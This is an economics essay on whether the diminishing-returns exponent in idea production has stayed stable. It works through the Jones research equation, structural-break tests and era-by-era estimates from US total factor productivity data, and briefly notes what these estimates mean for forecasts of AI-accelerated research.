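# Is the Decline in Research Productivity Stable Over Time? The Evidence from Long Data Series

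## Research productivity and the exponent behind its decline

Research productivity is the growth that a given amount of research effort yields. It has fallen for decades in most of the industries and technologies for which economists have long records. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known work on the subject, reports that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Growth models usually explain such declines with one constant exponent, which measures how much harder each advance makes the next.

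Research productivity could have fallen for eighty years whether that exponent stayed constant or changed along the way, so the decline alone does not show that the exponent is constant. The two histories can look much alike in a chart of the past and still imply different futures.

Stating the question precisely requires three quantities. The first is the technology level, written A, which for a whole economy usually means total factor productivity (TFP). Output can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because the same people and machines produce more. TFP measures only the last of these. Economists calculate it as a remainder. For example, if output grows by 3% and extra labour and capital account for two points of that, TFP has grown by 1%. This remainder also includes the effects of things other than new ideas, such as workers moving from badly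 run firms to better ones, but no better measure exists for a whole economy. In narrower fields, A is something one can count, such as transistors on a chip or bushels per acre.

Research effort, S, is roughly the number of researchers at work. Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by S. Suppose 100,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and 400,000 produce the same 2% today. Research productivity has dropped to a quarter of its old level, even though growth has not slowed. Most of the measured decline in the United States likewise comes from rising research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of their article, estimate that American research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

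### The research equation

The standard account of the decline is a single equation:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this equation the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones. Their paper, *Estimating Idea Production*, surveys ways to fit it to data.

The opportunity level θ is a multiplier. A new instrument or general-purpose technology could raise it, making all research more fruitful without changing anything else in the equation. The crowding exponent λ measures the effect of having more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The difficulty exponent β determines the long decline in research productivity. When A rises by 1%, research productivity falls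 by β percent, other things equal.

Many economists write the same equation for the yearly addition to A instead of its growth rate. Multiplying both sides by A gives

yearly addition to A = θ × A^(1−β) × S^λ

and the exponent on A in this version is the feedback exponent φ, so that φ = 1 − β. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use this form and attach the two customary images to it. With φ above zero, existing knowledge helps researchers add more, and they stand on the shoulders of giants. With φ below zero they are fishing out a pond, and every catch leaves less for the next boat.

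The following example shows how much the size of β matters. A technology starts out growing at 2% a year, research effort stays constant for a century, and λ is 1.

| β | φ | Level of A after 100 years (start = 1) | Growth rate by then | Effort needed to keep the old growth rate once A has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.4 | 2% | unchanged |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.4% | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.7% | 2 times |
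| 3.1 | −2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3% | 8.6 times |
| 7.2 | −6.2 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 147 times |

If β = 0, a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year. If β = 1, they produce the same absolute gain every year. A crop yield that rises by two bushels per acre this year rises by two bushels again next year, and the percentage growth falls only because the base is larger. If β is above 1, the absolute gains also shrink.

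Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, an early short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, objected that constant exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it should be no surprise, on this view, that the next doubling takes more people than the first. The objection is fair for chips. Their β is well below 1, so one researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than a predecessor did in 1971, and only the percentage gain per researcher has fallen. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, remarking that a more accurate title for their paper might be a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For the American economy and most crops, however, the estimates of β are above 1, so a fixed research staff would add less each year in both absolute and percentage terms.

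### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which economic growth comes from the deliberate search for ideas, set β = 0 and λ = 1. With these values, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth indefinitely, and a government that permanently enlarges its research workforce, for example through a subsidy, permanently raises the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues treat these two results as equivalent, so the value of β matters to policy as well as to theory.

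Jones argued in 1995 that the data did not support models in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Research effort in the United States had risen enormously, which should have raised growth sharply, but growth had stayed flat or slipped. Jones kept the idea that research drives growth and dropped the assumption that β is zero.

With β above zero, steady growth takes more than a steady research workforce. For A to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the research equation has to stay constant too, so the drag from a rising A must exactly cancel the push from a rising S:

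β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S

The growth rate of A therefore equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/β, the returns ratio r. In such an economy, a research subsidy still raises the level of technology, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research workforce grows.

In the late 1990s several economists, including Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, proposed a way to save Romer's assumption. They argued that national totals could mislead because a growing economy also makes more kinds of product. If each product has its own research team and the number of products rises in step with the number of researchers, then effort and growth per product are both flat, and research productivity within each product line may never have fallen. National data cannot rule this out, so testing it requires data on individual product lines.

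### How Bloom and colleagues measure the decline

Bloom and colleagues did this for chips, four crops, medical research, a large sample of listed firms and the whole economy. They use nearly the same method each time. They take a measure of output with a meaningful growth rate, smooth it or average it over several years, and compare it with the research aimed at improving it.

Research effort is usually recorded as spending, which is a poor measure of it over long periods. Salaries make up much of that spending and rise as the economy grows richer, so a laboratory that employs the same fifty people for forty years will report steeply rising spending, even after correction for consumer prices. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending by the average earnings of people with four or more years of college. This gives an effective number of researchers, which is how many such people the money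 could have hired.

The choice of wage affects some estimates of β more than others. As college attendance spread, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the average wage understates what a researcher of constant quality costs, and the method counts too many researchers. In their online appendix, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) reran the calculations with a wage that rises one percentage point a year faster. This lowered β for the whole economy to 2.5, well below the main estimate, but left it at 0.2 for chips.

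They also set λ = 1. Dividing growth by S then leaves θ × A^(−β), so Romer's hypothesis becomes the claim that this ratio stays constant. With this assumption, any crowding among researchers is counted as rising difficulty. When they used λ = 3/4 instead, the measured declines shrank by about a quarter, but nearly all of them remained.

It would be better to estimate λ from the data, but this isn't possible with the American series. TFP and research effort have risen so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that Erdil and colleagues estimate the 67 yearly observations are worth about three for telling λ and β apart. Economists can estimate the ratio of the two exponents from such data, but to estimate either one separately they must assume a value for the other.

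Once λ is fixed, β is the yearly rate of decline in research productivity divided by the yearly growth rate of A. Chip density grew about 35% a year while research productivity fell about 7%, which gives a β of 0.2. For the economy, research productivity fell roughly 5% a year while A grew roughly 1.5%, which gives a β above 3. Research productivity can therefore fall fast even when β is small, if A is growing fast.

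The estimated β varies widely between fields. In the working paper, it is 0.2 for chips, between 0.9 and 1.8 for listed firms, and as high as 7.2 for corn. For the whole economy, it is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published article. Even for a single crop, the estimate depends on which research is counted. Corn has a β of 7.2 under one definition of relevant research and 4.5 under another, while cotton goes from 2.5 to −0.9, a negative value that would mean cotton yields were getting easier to raise. The table gives no β for medical research because its output is not measured as a percentage growth rate, so the exponent would depend on the units.

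Some scholars doubt that research productivity has declined. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists their reasons: ideas may have become cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or technologies may have become less disruptive while research stayed as efficient. It also counts at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, which do not move together. But the more pressing problem for whether the exponent is constant is how Bloom and colleagues arrive at each β.

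### One number for a whole period

Each of these estimates is an average over decades. Erdil and colleagues reconstruct the calculation, which takes research productivity near the start and end of the period and divides its proportional fall by the proportional rise in A between the two dates. They advise against this shortcut because a noisy reading at either end can change the result considerably.

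Even with perfect readings, the calculation could not reveal a change in β along the way. If β were 1 during the first half of the rise in A (in proportional terms) and 5.2 during the second, the calculation would give 3.1, the same as if β had been 3.1 throughout. A one-off jump in θ halfway through would also go undetected and would lower the estimate of β. So the spread from 0.2 to 7.2 is good evidence that the exponent differs between fields, but it doesn't show whether the exponent is stable within a field.

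The share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s, and Ekerdt and Wu argue that this expansion had to draw in less able people. Using data on earnings and on moves between research and other jobs, they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. If they are right, part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from this fall in ability rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. Removing that part raises the models' predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85, which is equivalent to cutting the estimated β by nearly half.

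Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional because it should fade once the research share of the workforce stops rising. If they are right, a β estimated in the usual way will drop at that point, even though the true relation between old and new knowledge has not changed. An apparent change in the exponent can therefore come from how effort is measured.

In the steady-growth formula, long-run TFP growth depends on the value of β. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If that continues and λ = 1, a β of 3.1 implies long-run TFP growth of about 1.4% a year, enough to double TFP in fifty years. If β settled at 2, TFP would grow by about 2.2% a year and nearly triple over the same period. If it settled at 5, TFP would grow by less than 0.9% a year and end up little more than half again as high. A forecaster who extends the past with a fixed exponent assumes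 one of these paths and excludes the others.

Forecasts of automated research depend even more on the exponent, because they assume levels of research effort far outside the range in which anyone has measured it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the published β of 3.1, or 2.4 if λ is 3/4, in arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI research speeds itself up only if the return to research effort, relative to β, is greater than one. If β rises enough to bring that ratio below one, the forecast changes from accelerating to slowing progress, even if every other assumption stays the same.

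## How to test whether the exponent is stable

American research productivity has fallen by roughly 5% a year since the 1930s, but this steady decline is not evidence of a steady exponent. The decline rate and the exponent are different quantities, and when growth is steady, the decline rate provides no information about β.

Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by research effort, S. If A grows at a constant rate, research productivity therefore falls as fast as S rises. When S grows 6% a year, research productivity falls 6% a year, whatever the value of β. (All rates in these examples are continuously compounded.) The exponent β only determines how fast A grows. When λ = 1, A's growth rate is the growth rate of S divided by β.

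Suppose β = 3 and effort grows 6% a year, so that A grows 2% and research productivity falls 6%. If effort growth drops to 3%, A eventually grows 1% a year and research productivity falls 3%. The decline has slowed by half although β has not changed. If effort instead keeps growing at 6% while β halves to 1.5, growth in A eventually doubles to 4% and the decline rate returns to 6%.

The years between one steady state and the next are more informative. Taking logarithms of the research equation and differentiating gives the path, as long as θ is constant:

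yearly percentage change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S − β × growth rate of A

The table follows both economies along it, assuming that research productivity does not jump on the day of the change.

| | Before | Just after | 25 years later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort growth halves, β stays at 3** | | | | |
| Growth rate of A | 2% | 2% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Decline rate | 6% | 6% | 3.9% | 3% |
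| **β halves, effort growth stays at 6%** | | | | |
| Growth rate of A | 2% | 2% | 3.3% | 4% |
| Decline rate | 6% | 3% | 4.9% | 6% |

After twenty-five years, research productivity is falling more slowly than before in both economies, so the decline rate alone does not distinguish them. We can tell them apart by the growth of A, which has dropped in the economy that cut back on hiring and risen in the one where β fell.

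The same table shows how a popular shortcut can mislead. The shortcut estimates the returns ratio r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, but specify that it holds on a balanced growth path, meaning steady growth. Just after effort growth halves in the first economy, the ratio is 2/3. With λ = 1, that implies a β of 1.5, half its true value, although only the growth of effort has changed. The error can also be large in practice. For a chess program, Erdil and colleagues found that the shortcut gave a value of r nearly three times that from a full statistical fit.

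### The period estimate

A better method compares research productivity directly with A. With λ = 1, the research equation in logarithms becomes:

log research productivity = log θ − β × log A

On a chart with log A along the bottom and log research productivity up the side, this is a straight line. Its slope is −β and θ sets its height. If θ is constant, any two points on the line are enough to find the slope:

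β = −(change in log research productivity) / (change in log A)

This is the period estimate, which Bloom and colleagues used to calculate their published values. When A doubles, β is 1 if research productivity halves, 2 if it falls to a quarter, and 3 if it falls to an eighth.

The period estimate does not require steady growth, because time does not appear in the equation of the line. For the first economy in the table, it gives 3 over any stretch of years, while for the second it gives 3 before the change and 1.5 after it. This suggests testing stability by calculating β separately for the early and late parts of a series and comparing the results.

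In the earlier crop example, a fixed team of breeders raises yield by two bushels per acre every year. Yield grows by 4% a year when it is 50 bushels, and by 2% a year 25 years later, when it is 100 bushels. Research productivity has halved while A has doubled, so the period estimate of β is 1, the correct value.

In this example the decline rate falls from 4% a year to 2%, although effort and β are both constant. The decline should therefore slow when a fixed staff makes fixed absolute gains.

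The result changes if yields still rise by two bushels a year but research effort grows by 3% a year. The slope of the line at any point is then 1 plus the ratio of effort's growth rate to A's, which rises from 1.75 when yields are 50 bushels to 2.5 when they are 100. Therefore, when yields rise linearly while research effort grows exponentially, β must be rising, unless λ differs from 1 or θ has changed.

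The main weakness of the period estimate is noise in the growth rates at either end, which Bloom and colleagues reduce by averaging growth over a decade. Erdil and colleagues calculate in an appendix that such averaging biases β for US TFP by only a few percent, because the decades at the two ends are short compared with the gap of almost a century between them. Much of that advantage is lost in a test of stability, which has to divide the period into shorter pieces.

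Measurement error distorts β more over short periods, because TFP changes less. If TFP grows 1.5% a year, its logarithm rises by about 1.2 over 80 years but only 0.3 over 20. Recording growth in the final decade as 1.2% instead of 1.5% would then add about 0.2 to a β estimated over 80 years and more than 0.7 to one estimated over 20. Estimates for short periods will therefore scatter even if the exponent is constant.

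### What can pass for a change in β

The line on the chart does not have to be straight. Economists usually write the research equation with constant exponents, but Cunningham and colleagues instead treat the exponent as a local slope, which can differ from one level of technology to the next. One reason they give is a natural ceiling. Software that already runs at half the maximum efficiency of its hardware can at most double in efficiency. As it nears that limit, research productivity falls towards zero while A barely changes, so β rises without bound. Another reason is a bottleneck. If a task has two steps and researchers can speed up only one of them, further progress on that step eventually adds almost nothing to the speed of the whole task.

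Those would be real changes in the exponent. The period estimate can also move when β has not.

**A wrong value of λ.** If the true λ is not 1, the period estimate measures

β + (1 − λ) × (change in log S) / (change in log A)

If the true β is 2 and the true λ is 0.5, effort grows four times as fast as A in steady growth, and the period estimate is 4. If effort later stops growing, the second term disappears and the estimate drops to 2, which looks like a halving of the exponent even though neither β nor λ has changed. The error doesn't affect a test of stability while growth is steady, because the estimate stays at β/λ. It distorts the test when effort growth speeds up or slows down, which is when a change in β would be most interesting.

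Bloom and colleagues defend λ = 1 partly by arguing that another value would change the size of the trend in research productivity but not its direction. That supports their main finding, that research productivity has fallen, well, but it is less helpful here because a test of stability depends on the size of the fall in each period. They also point out that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. Trying to double research in a single year would duplicate a lot of work and use up the available talent, while a gradual expansion might do much less of either. If so, a burst of hiring would temporarily raise the period estimate, and a hiring freeze would lower it.

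**A jump in θ.** When the opportunity level changes, the period estimate measures

β − (change in log θ) / (change in log A)

A single invention can look like a change in the exponent, and more so in a shorter window. Suppose β is 3 and a new instrument permanently makes all research 50% more productive. If this happens within a 20-year window in which log A rises by 0.3, the estimate of β for that window is about 1.65. If it happens within an 80-year window in which log A rises by 1.2, the estimate is about 2.7.

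On the chart, a jump in θ lifts the whole line without changing its slope, while a change in β tilts the line. An economist who knows the date of the jump can estimate the slope separately before and after it and will get 3 both times. This method fails if θ rises gradually, as it might when laboratories take thirty years to adopt computers. If θ rises by half a percent for every 1% rise in A, the research equation is identical to one with a constant θ and a β that is lower by 0.5. No amount of data on A and S can distinguish the two cases, but outside evidence could, such as records of when laboratories bought the computers and what they did with them.

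A forecaster who mistakes a jump in θ for a fall in β will expect a temporary boom to last. In the economy with β = 3 and effort growing 6% a year, a one-off 50% rise in θ immediately lifts growth from 2% to 3%, but growth falls back to 2.4% after about twelve years and eventually returns to 2%. A fall in β from 3 to 2 raises growth to 3% more slowly, and growth then stays there for as long as effort keeps rising at the same rate.

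Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their results would be misleading if the early figures left out a lot of research and later figures gradually included more of it. Recorded effort would then rise faster than actual effort. Research productivity would seem to fall more steeply than it did while the records were improving, and β would seem to drop once they were complete. The definition of relevant research can have a similar effect. Erdil and colleagues note that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. The choice of count will therefore affect the early estimates of β more than the late ones.

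### What the American data can identify

The estimates so far have assumed a value for λ. If λ is unknown, both exponents must be estimated together from the data, and Erdil and colleagues show that the US series does little to determine them. They used Bloom and colleagues' figures for US TFP and research effort from 1948 to 2014. They could not run an ordinary regression on the logarithm of growth, because TFP fell in some years and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Instead, they added random shocks to the research equation and used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

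| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r = λ/β, given that λ is above zero | 0.25 | 0.056 |

A standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to differ from the true value by chance, and the usual margin is about two standard errors either way. For β, that gives a range from about 0.5 to more than 10. If β were 0.5, the American economy would have milder diminishing returns than most of the firms and crops that Bloom and colleagues studied, while a β of 10 would mean that research productivity fell by a factor of a thousand each time TFP doubled.

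The margins are this wide because TFP and research effort have risen so closely together. An economy with β = 4 and λ = 1 will look much like one with β = 8 and λ = 2. Erdil and colleagues get their figure of about three effective observations from a rule of thumb, multiplying the number of observations by 0.051, which is one minus the squared correlation. Three observations are too few to estimate two exponents, let alone to check whether either has changed.

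The data do not even establish that research effort matters. If λ were zero, meaning that the number of researchers had no effect on TFP, a result at least this favourable to an effect would still occur about 13% of the time. Economists normally want that figure below 5%. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six of them. They conclude that anyone who believes researchers drive American TFP growth must believe it for other reasons. Such reasons are easy to find, and Erdil and colleagues accept that β is well above zero if λ is 1, but that value of λ comes from the economist's judgement rather than the series.

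Another problem is that firms may hire more researchers when a field looks promising. If they do, θ and S rise together, and the estimate of λ includes some of the effect of θ. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects growth only through research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but did not find a convincing candidate.

The returns ratio r is estimated much more precisely, with a standard error of 0.056, but only if refits with a negative λ are left out. Including them raises the standard error to 17.4, because the estimated β is close to zero in some refits, which makes the ratio extreme. Excluding the refits with a negative λ seems reasonable, since a negative λ would mean that extra researchers slow progress. For US TFP, then, the practical test is whether r has been stable, although a change in r could come from λ as easily as from β.

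### How a structural-break test works

Estimates of the exponent from different periods will differ somewhat by chance, even if the exponent is stable. A structural-break test checks whether they differ by more than chance alone would usually produce. In the classic version, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, the researcher picks a date, fits the equation separately to the years before and after it, and tests the gap between the two sets of estimates.

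Chow's test is valid only if the researcher chooses the break date without having looked at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Everyone associates that year with a slowdown because output did slow down afterwards. A test for a break in 1974 therefore uses a date chosen with knowledge of the data, and the ordinary threshold for significance no longer applies. Similarly, an economist who sees a kink in a chart of research productivity and then tests for a break at that date will far too often find one that isn't real.

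The alternative is to treat the date of the break as unknown, run the test at every possible date and keep the largest result. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but for about thirty years nobody knew how large that result had to be to count as evidence of a break.

The critical value must be larger when the test searches for a break date than when it checks a single date, because testing many dates makes a large result more likely by chance. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least eight times on about 5% of attempts. If ten fair coins are each tossed ten times, the best one has at least eight heads about 43% of the time. Tests at neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so they are less independent than the ten coins, but searching among them still inflates the best result.

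The thresholds in use today come from the econometrician Donald Andrews. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews 2003) gives the corrected values. For a break in one parameter to be significant at the 5% level, the test statistic must exceed 3.79 if the researcher tests only the midpoint of the sample, and 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70% of dates. The statistic is the square of the number of standard errors between the estimates before and after the break. The estimates must therefore differ by about 2.9 standard errors after a search, compared with 1.9 for a single date. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews these methods and applies them to labour productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing.

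Even the higher threshold can be too lenient in a short series. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012), a set of lectures, tests for a break in a forecasting equation for US GDP using about 200 quarterly observations, three times as many as the American research series has. By the standard thresholds, the evidence for a break was very strong, with a p-value of 0.008. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no break occurred.) When Hansen simulated the test on artificial data without a break, the p-value rose to 0.106, which most economists would not count as evidence. The date of the supposed break was just as uncertain. One standard method placed it within a three-year interval and another within a thirty-year one.

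A search also has to leave out the years near each end of the sample, because a split there would leave too little data on one side. For data from 1948 to 2014, leaving out 15% at each end removes about ten years from each, so the test can look for breaks only between about 1958 and 2004. It could barely detect a more recent change in the exponent, which is the kind that would matter most to a forecaster.

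The standard thresholds also assume variables that fluctuate around a stable level, but A and S both trend upwards for decades. Hansen excludes such variables from the 1992 tests because they need a different statistical theory. Hansen also explains in the lectures that a large test statistic may reflect a break in an explanatory variable rather than in its effect, so a sudden slowdown in the growth of research effort (S) could be mistaken for a break in β. Published break tests of the research equation must address both problems before their results are informative.

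A test can reject stability even if the exponent did not change on one particular date. The textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* points out that the search test also rejects when a coefficient drifts slowly. Even after a rejection, the exponent may not have changed at all. Hansen warns that omitting an important variable from an equation can make stable coefficients look unstable, and θ is a variable that nobody observes. Adding a break to the equation improves the fit to past data, but Hansen also asks what rules out a future shift if past events could shift the coefficients.

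### A rough power calculation

The opposite error, missing a real break, is at least as serious, and a test with little data may miss even a large one. Hansen (1992) tested whether the persistence of growth in American output was constant from 1889 to 1987. The estimates for three successive periods were −0.12, 0.60 and 0.05, yet the test did not reject constant persistence. In simulations where persistence did vary, the test detected the change only 30% of the time. When the size of the random shocks also varied, it did so only 11% of the time, barely above the 10% false-alarm rate that the test allows.

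Nothing suggests that US TFP would give a better test. A rough calculation, not from Erdil and colleagues, uses their standard error of 2.51 for β. Suppose the sample is split into two equally informative halves. The estimate of β from each half then has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 3.5, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 5. To pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the estimates would have to differ by about 10, more than three times the published value of 3.1.

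The same steps for r give a standard error of 0.11 for the difference and a threshold of about 0.22. This threshold is more useful but still coarse, since r is only 0.25. The thresholds for both β and r assume that the researcher knew the break date in advance. If the researcher had to search for the date, they rise to about 15 for β and 0.33 for r, so r could fall to zero without the test rejecting stability.

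With λ = 1, an r of 0.25 corresponds to a β of 4. If β had doubled to 8 halfway through the period, r would have dropped by 0.125. Even if we knew the date of that change, the test would miss it about four times in five.

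## US total factor productivity since the 1930s

Bloom and colleagues measure US research output by TFP growth, using data from two sources. The figures for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon, and those from 1950 on come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover the private business sector. They average growth over each decade, except that their last observation, "the 2000s", runs from 2000 to 2014.

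Bloom and colleagues make one change to the official figures. The bureau counts research and other intellectual property as capital, alongside machines and buildings, and subtracts its contribution when calculating TFP. They add this contribution back because the research equation counts it as part of what research produces.

Bloom and colleagues base their measure of research effort on investment in intellectual property in the national accounts. Most of this investment is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. Including these items makes little difference. In their online appendix, they compare the series with a count of full-time American researchers and find the two very similar.

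### Splitting the fall by era

Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of 8.0 between the 1960s and the 2000s, and by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Together with the 41-fold fall since the 1930s, these figures imply that it fell by a factor of 5.1 between the 1930s and the 1960s (41 divided by 8.0) and by a factor of 4.7 between the 1960s and the 1980s (8.0 divided by 1.7).

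Estimating β for each period also requires the rise in A over that period. One option is to assume that TFP grew 1.5% a year throughout, roughly its average in the data of Bloom and colleagues. Another is to use *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022), which describes post-war American TFP as a straight line that rises by 0.0245 a year when TFP in 1947 is set to 1. Extended back to 1935, this line implies that TFP grew 3.5% a year in the mid-1930s but only 1% by 2007, because the same gain is added each year to a growing base.

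The table applies both assumptions, measuring each era between the midpoints of its decades and setting λ = 1.

| | 1930s to 1960s | 1960s to 1980s | 1980s to 2000s | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in research productivity | 5.1-fold | 4.7-fold | 1.7-fold | 41-fold |
| Decline rate | 5.4% | 7.7% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| β if TFP grew 1.5% a year | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| β if TFP followed the straight line | 2.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

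The estimates for the whole period are close to the 3.4 and 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues published. Within the period, though, β seems to rise to more than 5 and then fall by well over half.

A simpler explanation for much of the change in the decline rate is that research effort grew more slowly. Bloom and colleagues attribute the entire fall in research productivity since the 1980s to rising effort, which means that effort rose about 1.7-fold, or about 2.4% a year, and that TFP grew about as fast in the 2000s as in the 1980s. Effort had grown 5.2% a year over the previous fifty years. In steady growth the decline rate follows the growth of effort, so one would expect research productivity to decline more slowly after the 1980s.

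The change in the estimated β is harder to dismiss because the period estimate accounts for the growth of research effort, but it depends on a few decade averages.

### How much of the difference could be noise

According to Philippon, annual TFP growth has had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points since the Second World War. If the years are independent, a ten-year average has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is large compared with a growth rate of between 1% and 2%.

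The 1980s matter most because they end the middle era and begin the last one. If chance made growth in that decade look too low, research productivity would seem to fall too steeply before the 1980s and too gently afterwards. Suppose the true growth rate was 1.8% and the recorded one 1.3%, the value on the straight line. An error of that size in one decade is ordinary. Correcting it would lower the estimate of β from 5.3 to 4.2 for the middle era and raise it from 2.2 to 3.5 for the last, removing most of the apparent change.

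The two estimates differ by 3.1, with a standard error of about 3.3 after combining the likely errors in all three decade averages. Even if the errors were half as large, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for a break at a known date, and the dates here are not independent of the data. Joining the first two eras also narrows the difference to about 1.0, with β at 3.2 up to the 1980s and 2.2 after.

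The estimate for the first era is no more certain. Before the war, TFP growth had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so a ten-year average has a standard error of about 1.5. The data source also changes around 1950, within this era. If Gordon's method gives systematically higher or lower growth rates than the bureau's would have, the difference biases the estimate of β.

Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, because TFP growth increased by more than research effort did. This is hard to reconcile with any constant exponent, since research productivity cannot rise while A is rising if β is positive, θ is constant and λ is 1. Noise could explain such a small increase. So could a rise in θ, for example if computers made many kinds of research easier. The rise in θ would not have to be large. If θ was 22% higher in the 2000s than in the 1980s, the true β for the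 last era on the straight-line path is 3.0, the same as for the whole period.

### Problems with the effort series

Data on research effort are weakest for the earliest years. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) point out in *Is Growth Additive?* that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and that data on it are usually missing before the Second World War. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones of the research equation.) If American firms and inventors did twice as much research in the 1930s as recorded, research productivity fell only 2.6-fold by the 1960s, and β for the first era drops from 2.3 to 1.3. This correction would widen the gap between the first era and the middle one.

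For recent decades, the main omission from the series is foreign research. American companies use ideas from Germany, Japan and, more recently, China, and the number of researchers abroad has grown faster than US research effort. The appendix by Bloom and colleagues includes a count of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That count rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and the mid-2010s, or about 3.6% a year. A wider count that adds China and Russia rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3.1% a year.

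Bloom and colleagues use these counts to show that research productivity would fall as much or more under a broader definition of effort. The counts also provide a check on whether β fell after the 1980s. The straight-line estimate for the 1980s to the 2000s is 2.2, but it rises to 3.2 if effort grew at the OECD rate and to 2.7 if it grew at the rate of the wider count. Both figures are close to the average for the whole period. However, the OECD count begins only in 1981, and the same correction might well raise the estimates for the earlier eras too, since Europe and Japan also expanded their research after the war.

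Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen, which has the opposite effect. Erdil and colleagues note that dividing spending by the average graduate's wage does not fully correct for this fall in ability, because the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researcher quality fell by 49% over 57 years, or about 1.2% a year. If the fall was spread evenly, quality-adjusted effort grew more slowly than unadjusted effort in every year. The estimates of β become 4.5 for the middle era and 1.1 for the last, leaving the gap between them as wide as before. The timing of the fall matters more than its size. In the extreme case where it all happened between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s, the middle era's estimate drops to 3.0 and the last era's stays at 2.2. On Ekerdt and Wu's account, quality should have fallen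 most when research's share of employment was rising fastest.

Each of these corrections is about as large as the change in β it is supposed to help measure. The exponent since the 1980s could be anywhere from about 1 to a little over 3, depending on whose research is counted and when its quality fell.

### The breaks of 1973, 1996 and 2004

Historians of American productivity usually work with growth rates and divide the post-war decades at three dates. TFP grew fast until 1973, then slowed until the mid-1990s, when it revived as firms invested heavily in information technology. It slowed again around 2004. Bloom and colleagues report that Gordon regards 1996 to 2004 as a temporary interruption of the slowdown and expects growth at best to return to its 1973 to 1996 pace. The slowdown of the mid-2000s also affected the large European economies.

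TFP growth depends on effort and θ as well as β, so a break in growth need not mean a break in β. The break dates still help explain the table, because the estimate for the middle era compares a decade before 1973 with a decade after it, so the whole 1973 slowdown counts as rising difficulty. If β were instead constant at 3.0, θ would have had to halve between the 1960s and the 1980s to explain the steep fall, which is a large change in something nobody observes. However, the steep fall is less than one and a half standard errors from what β = 3.0 predicts, so it may need no special explanation.

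A more basic doubt about these dates is that they depend on how we expect TFP to grow. Dating the slowdown to 1973 means expecting TFP to grow by the same percentage each year.

### Constant gains

Philippon compares two hypothetical forecasts of US TFP through 2019, both based on data from 1947 to 1983. One assumes a constant percentage growth rate, and the other assumes a constant yearly gain. The constant-percentage forecast is far too high. The constant-gain forecast is close to the actual path, which shows no slowdown relative to it.

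Philippon repeats the exercise with rolling forecasts from 1890 to 2019, using data compiled by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat. Ten- and twenty-year forecast errors are 25% to 40% larger when the forecaster assumes percentage growth. In a separate series by John Fernald, TFP growth falls from about 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010, while the absolute yearly gain shows no trend.

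The last result depends on how one treats education. Fernald's headline measure removes the effect of a better-educated workforce, and with that measure the yearly gain shrinks by about two-fifths over the period. This downward trend is not statistically significant, but the straight line may still partly reflect the expansion of schooling, which a rich country cannot repeat indefinitely.

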